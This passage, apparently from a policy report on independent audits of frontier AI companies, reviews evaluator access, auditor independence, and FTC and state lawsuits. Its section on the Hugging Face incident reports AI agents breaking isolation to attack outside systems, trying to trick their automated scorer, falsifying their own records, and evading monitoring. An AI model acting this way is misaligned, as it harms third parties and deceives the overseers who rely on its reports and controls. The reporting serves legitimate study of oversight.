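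She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and outside review of the assessors' work. Schellman sells AI assessments, so it would probably benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. Her criticism is still sound, because anyone can read the Accord and see that these definitions are missing.

The table compares the arrangements. "Pays" refers to fees for the work, so it leaves out free use of a company's models.

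| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The company | Varies; METR takes no fee | Usually the model, often for days | Varies; some evaluators publish in full |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Meant to resemble an employee's | More limited rights than METR's |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's own funds | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | METR, after narrow redactions |
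| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | METR takes no fee | Selected models, data and staff | Varies; OpenAI can redact |
| The Accord's auditors | Each company | Each company | Not defined | No duty to publish |

Under all of these arrangements, the company decides how to respond to a bad finding. As announced, none of them lets an evaluator delay a model's release. METR could publish a report calling one of Anthropic's models dangerous, and Anthropic could still release it the same day, though it would face pressure to explain why.

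The Accord's board committees could overrule such a decision, and OpenAI already has a safety committee with some power of this kind. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reports testimony that the committee twice formally asked to delay a model's release and met no resistance. But the group also found that little is known about when or why the committee made these requests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

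In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation that OpenAI let three outsiders carry out, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a general account of the terms of the arrangement. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it.

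The investigation went like this:

1. On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why.
2. The investigators spent two days at OpenAI, where they worked from about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning that OpenAI had selected.
3. They came back for two days in early August to ask how OpenAI had put the data together and to run more experiments.
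4. After they pointed out that the records were incomplete, OpenAI gave them a much larger set and invited them back for another two days.
5. To check the new set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that they now had a bit over 90 per cent of the relevant activity.

By the end they had about 1,300 records and had talked to nine OpenAI researchers. If they had stopped after the two days of visits originally planned, the public would have got a less complete account, based on records the company had picked.

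The investigation also corrected OpenAI's account of why its agents attacked. In July, according to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it went beyond what they had been asked to do.

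These agents were trying to deceive the system that judged them, not just get the answers, so guarding the answers better might not have solved the problem. The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of the cases examined. These falsifications were all small experiments and easy to spot, but they matter to an auditor who relies on such records.

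OpenAI's August report drew partly on the investigation, so its findings aren't fully independent evidence. The investigators neither saw the report before publication nor checked its claims. They also couldn't query the main model involved, an internal model that OpenAI had isolated after the attack.

The investigators had so much material that they needed AI agents to analyse most of it. The agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Outsiders will probably face this problem whenever agents produce more records than people can read.

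Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their findings. An evaluator with a legal right of access wouldn't depend on companies' invitations.

Most of the seven questions were typical of an evaluation. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, whether OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem properly, and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did in one week, but it gives much less evidence about why the company failed to stop them.

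METR and Redwood later examined part of what the agreement had left out. One employee from each spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and in October METR reported that the two had found several new weaknesses. This was closer to an audit, because they tested whether a control worked.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests. The company deserves some credit for telling the public, but outsiders who rely on its disclosures can't tell how many other breaches it missed. METR says it has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. It wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

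### Who checks the auditors

Evaluators have begun to write standards for themselves. Several have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that includes questions about the conditions of an evaluation and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. Because SecureBio answered those questions, readers know that it had four days to test Astra, but answering them could not get it the full twenty.

California's new scheme for approving auditors comes from two 2026 laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began as a proposal for state-approved private organisations to certify AI companies, and an early version would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries. An early version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. The final laws may differ from these drafts.

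If a certificate protected companies from lawsuits, they would have a strong reason to want one, but also a reason to look for the least demanding certifier. The state would have to check certifiers' work and remove any who are careless. Similarly, a register of auditors doesn't protect anyone unless the agency acts on the complaints it receives. These laws will matter more once Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028.

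Companies pay their own financial auditors, which can discourage the auditors from challenging them. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. Andersen could have lost both the auditing and the other work if its auditors had challenged Enron's managers.

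In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. It also put a board committee in charge of hiring the auditor and created a public body to inspect audit firms. Companies still pay their auditors, but their managers have less power over the auditors. The Accord includes a board committee, but it doesn't ban auditors from selling other services or create a body to inspect them.

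It may be better to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. Economists tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Under the normal system, factories hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

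AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and Anthropic might accept one, since it wants pooled money. The Federation of American Scientists proposes federally funded research centres as another source of independent assessors for the government's own reviews of frontier models. These centres don't depend on developers for money and already have secure buildings and technical staff.

Assigning evaluators at random would be harder in AI than in Gujarat. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted laws on independent checks, told NPR that the world has only a few dozen evaluation organisations. Few could evaluate a whole frontier company at short notice. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which is a large sum for a non-profit but much less than the $1 billion that Accenture expects to invest.

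## Whether customers and courts can enforce the promises

If an AI company breaks a voluntary promise, customers can switch to a competitor. Courts may also be able to punish the company under laws that long predate such promises.

Customers can enforce a promise only if they care about the risk, can tell careful suppliers from careless ones, and can switch. Diners in Los Angeles met all three conditions after 1998, when the county began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. They wanted to avoid food poisoning, could see each restaurant's grade, and could usually find another restaurant nearby. Economists found that customers began to favour cleaner restaurants and that inspection scores rose.

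Buyers of AI are in a weaker position, partly because much of the harm from a frontier model would fall on people who never bought it. In July 2026, for example, the immediate victim of OpenAI's agents was Hugging Face, not the businesses that pay for ChatGPT. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, argues that people who rely on connected computers shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

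If a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year, so it would be worth spending $5 million a year to remove the risk. But if only 1 per cent of the damage would fall on the developer's customers, their expected loss is $100,000 a year, and customers thinking only of their own losses wouldn't pay more than that.

Customers also struggle to compare suppliers, because system cards report different tests and audit reports are often confidential. Even a customer who wants to switch may not find a safer supplier. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said every major AI laboratory had identified the problem that California was suing OpenAI over. A business that left OpenAI for Anthropic after the attack on Hugging Face would have moved to a company whose own models had breached three organisations.

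### What buyers say and what they do

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half said they were more concerned than excited, and 10 per cent said the reverse. The question didn't cover which AI company they trusted or whether they would pay more for a safer product.

A larger survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About four in five said they would be more willing to trust an AI system with assurances such as independent checks. But about two-thirds of the employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking it. People may want safeguards and still use a product without them because it saves time.

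Businesses may demand more. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), Lisa Falzone of Athena Security said that going through a federal review could become "a meaningful trust signal in procurement". Trevor Horwitz of TrustNet, which helps companies comply with security standards, thought taking part could become an unofficial requirement. Both sell security products or services, and they were predicting what customers would want rather than reporting what they had bought. They made these predictions in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

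SOC 2 reports are a precedent, since they also began as voluntary and are now important to many business buyers. But buyers want those reports to protect their own data, and it is much less clear that they would insist on an equally thorough report about whether a model might attack someone else.

A certificate can also mislead the people who rely on it. In 2011 the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites that bought a privacy certificate from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without one. Dishonest sites had more to gain from the certificate. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it claimed to make, and the company paid $200,000 to settle.

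OpenAI kept a very large number of its users after the attack on Hugging Face. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that, according to lawsuits filed in October 2026, three months after the attack, ChatGPT still had nearly half the American chatbot market. That figure alone doesn't show whether OpenAI's share had fallen, or whether the users who stayed knew about the attack.

### When users' trust can make companies careful

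*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses evolutionary game theory to study when trust leads to safe AI. In its model, as in Han and colleagues', successful behaviour spreads by imitation. Each round involves a user, a developer and a regulator, who could be a government official or a private auditor.

The user decides whether to trust the AI system and use it, the developer decides whether to make it safe, and the regulator decides whether to enforce the rules. In one set of figures from the paper:

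- The user gains 4 from a safe system and nothing from staying away. An unsafe system may still be somewhat useful, or it may do more harm than good.
- The developer earns 4 when someone uses its system. Making it safe costs 0.5, and a working regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5.
- The regulator also earns 4 when someone uses the system, but doing its job costs at least 0.5.

Regulators receive a payoff of 4 whether or not they do any work, so they stop working. Developers then face no fines and save 0.5 by being unsafe. Bigger fines don't help, because nobody imposes them. Users keep using unsafe AI if it is still somewhat useful to them, and otherwise stop using AI.

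Alalawi and colleagues then let users in their model find out whether a regulator does its job and refuse to use AI when it doesn't. A regulator that doesn't do its job now earns nothing. One that does earns 3.5 if all users behave this way and all developers are safe. When everyone uses AI, developers earn more by being safe as long as more than a third of regulators do their job. But if doing the job costs a regulator 5, it loses 1 and does better by doing nothing.

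In the model, users can discipline companies indirectly by trusting only systems that a good checker has examined. This works only if users know which checkers are good and checking is fairly cheap. The Accord doesn't require companies to publish their auditors' findings, so customers may have no way to learn which auditors are careful. The researchers also point out that checking a frontier model is expensive.

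Paying regulators a bonus for every unsafe developer they catch works less well. When regulators are active, developers act safely, so regulators have nobody to catch and stop working. Developers then become careless again, and the cycle repeats.

The model leaves out important features of the AI market. It assumes users can't choose between suppliers, so it can't show whether a careful company would win customers from a careless one. It also counts only harm to users. If an unsafe AI system mostly endangered other people, its users might be happy to keep using it.

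*Trust or Check?* (2026), a related study, treats trust as checking less often. It concludes that AI companies can shift more and more risk onto users who trust them fully. This gives some support to the sceptics' worry that pledges lead people to accept more risk.

### How a broken promise can break the law

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices in the United States. The FTC explained in a 1983 policy statement what it looks for, and gave failing to perform promised services as one example of a practice that had been found deceptive. Suppose an AI company's sales page says that outside experts test every model before release, but the company skips the test for its newest model. To win a case, the FTC would need to show that:

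1. The company made a claim, or left something out, in a way likely to mislead its customers.
2. Customers acting reasonably would have been misled. They could fairly take "every model" to include the newest one.
3. The claim was material, meaning important to a customer's decision to buy or use the product.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured, according to an outline of advertising law from ANA (2025), the advertisers' trade association. It also generally doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. If a company skipped a safety test it had promised, the FTC could therefore act before the model hurt anybody.

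A vague claim such as "we take safety seriously" is much harder to challenge than a specific one, because the FTC generally doesn't pursue boasts that ordinary customers wouldn't take literally.

A company might also argue that it made its promise to the president and that no customer relied on it. Mark Zuckerberg weakened that argument for Meta by saying that the Accord was meant to assure customers. The argument would be even weaker for any company that repeated the promise in its advertising.

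An FTC case over a false claim usually ends in an order to stop making it. The FTC can issue the order through its own proceedings or ask a federal court for an injunction, and many companies agree to an order without a trial. In 2024 the FTC accused Evolv, which sells AI-powered security scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well the scanners detected weapons. Evolv settled by agreeing not to make unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

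The Federal Trade Commission has limited power to make a company pay for deceiving customers. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the commission's power to seek injunctions doesn't allow it to win refunds for consumers. It has other ways to seek refunds, but they are slower or cover fewer cases. A company generally pays no civil penalty for a first deception unless it also broke a more specific rule.

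Facebook agreed to an FTC order about privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion after the FTC accused it of breaking that order. An AI company under a similar order would risk a much larger penalty for its next false claim than for its first. But an order against false claims may still let the company drop the promise and continue the practice that broke it.

### The FTC investigates

On 30 September 2026, the day after the Accord was signed, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies. The agency was looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) cites reports that the investigation had been under way for months.

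Two weeks later the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that each was more than 50 pages long, with questions about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. Records of the safeguards and marketing would let investigators compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The FTC also planned to make executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations.

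The FTC could bring an unfairness case even against a company that had never made a safety promise. The FTC considers a practice unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Such a case might be difficult to bring after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because the FTC would have to show substantial harm to consumers.

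The FTC confirmed the investigation but didn't say whether it had found any violations. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's AI task force, so he helps set the administration's policy on the companies his agency is investigating.

### The states sue

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding better safeguards for chatbots. Six months later, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT. LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety* reports that Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind", to which the state replied "Not so".

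On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They say the company misled people into thinking it tested ChatGPT adequately. Most of their accusations are about harm to users, particularly children, but some also mention the agents that attacked other companies. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*, Arkansas wants a court to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI adds safeguards.

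Texas sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, later that month. In a statement published by The Post Newspaper (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026), the state's attorney general quoted OpenAI's founding promise to develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Such a broad promise would be very hard to test in court.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, when it had missed signs that agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI broke its own internal policies and admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from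 the practices.

California also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers or interferes with a whole community. A government can use this claim to protect people who never bought anything from OpenAI or read its promises. But judges may not accept that testing software is a nuisance. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the state's allegations.

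OpenAI denies that it has been careless or secretive. It says it has published detailed reports on the attack, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also says California is singling it out. In response to the other states, it has pointed to its parental controls and protections for teenagers.

Breaking state consumer law can be expensive. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, but there were very many violations. California has used the same unfair competition law against OpenAI. By comparison, the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

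California also had more direct leverage over OpenAI, because in 2025 the company needed the state attorney general's approval to restructure its business. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says that Bonta signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. A government can make a voluntary promise binding when a company needs something from it, but few companies will need that kind of approval.

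### Investors and injured people

Investors can sue if a company's false safety claims cost them money. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, they have to show that the company misled them about something important, did so knowingly or recklessly, and caused their loss. To prove that the company caused their loss, they usually have to show that the share price fell when the truth came out.

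American courts have treated vague and specific promises differently. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by investors in Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's ethics code. The judges said such codes express aspirations, not facts. But in 2012 a judge allowed investors to sue Massey Energy, a coal company that had presented itself as a leader in safety before an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. The case settled for $265 million.

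An AI company that falsely told investors it had tested every model would look more like Massey, while one that only said it believed in responsible AI would look more like Hewlett-Packard. Neither case gives a company much reason to worry about harm that wouldn't affect its share price.

People harmed by an AI system can sue for negligence. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. A safety pledge can help them show what reasonable care means. If a company's own framework requires a test for dangerous cyber abilities and the company skips it, a victim can argue that the company itself thought the test was necessary. A court can treat the broken pledge as evidence of negligence, but that evidence usually doesn't settle the case.

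Victims could also cite other companies' promises. In a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Most tug companies didn't provide radios either, but the court still held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI company might therefore be liable even if it takes the same precautions as its competitors. Someone suing a company that never signed the Accord could point to the six signatories as evidence that hiring an outside auditor is practical.

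A contract may cap the damages a customer can recover from an AI company, but other people harmed by the same model never agreed to that cap. However, American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses. A victim would also have to show that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm, which is difficult if nobody outside the company understands why the model behaved as it did.

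Most negligence suits over AI so far are about chatbots and their users. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* mentions seven suits filed in California in November 2025 over suicides and delusions, and another over a murder in Connecticut. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue most of her claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the company had been negligent.

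### The risk of vaguer promises

Deception law, like SB 53, gives companies a reason to promise less, and Nike's experience suggests the risk is real. An activist sued Nike in 1998 under California's unfair competition law, claiming it had misled the public about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the state's highest court let the case go ahead, and Nike held back its next corporate responsibility report. It settled in 2003 for $1.5 million.

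Nike resumed reporting in 2005, when it also published a list of its suppliers' factories. Customers, campaigners and investors may still want specific information, and a company that gives them only slogans may lose their trust.

An AI company's honest warnings can also be used against it in court. California uses OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that the company knew the danger. Florida says OpenAI had warned in its own documents since 2023 that its model could coach people on committing crimes. A lawyer might conclude that a system card should say less about what could go wrong. Courts could reduce this problem by punishing companies for ignoring a known danger but giving them some credit for disclosing it.

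Silence would protect a company from only some kinds of claim.

| Claim | Who can bring it | Can a company avoid it by promising nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The FTC or a state, and customers in many states | Mostly, unless its silence misleads customers |
| Unfair practice | The FTC or a state, and customers in some states | No |
| Public nuisance | Usually a government | No |
| Securities fraud | Investors who traded the company's shares | Mostly, unless its silence makes other statements misleading |
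| Negligence | People the company harmed | No |

Deception and securities claims pose the greatest risk to companies that make specific promises, and they do little about a careless developer that promises nothing. The other three could apply to every developer, so they are more useful for setting a minimum standard for all of them. But they usually come after the damage is done, and American courts would struggle to collect money from a foreign developer with no staff or assets in the United States.
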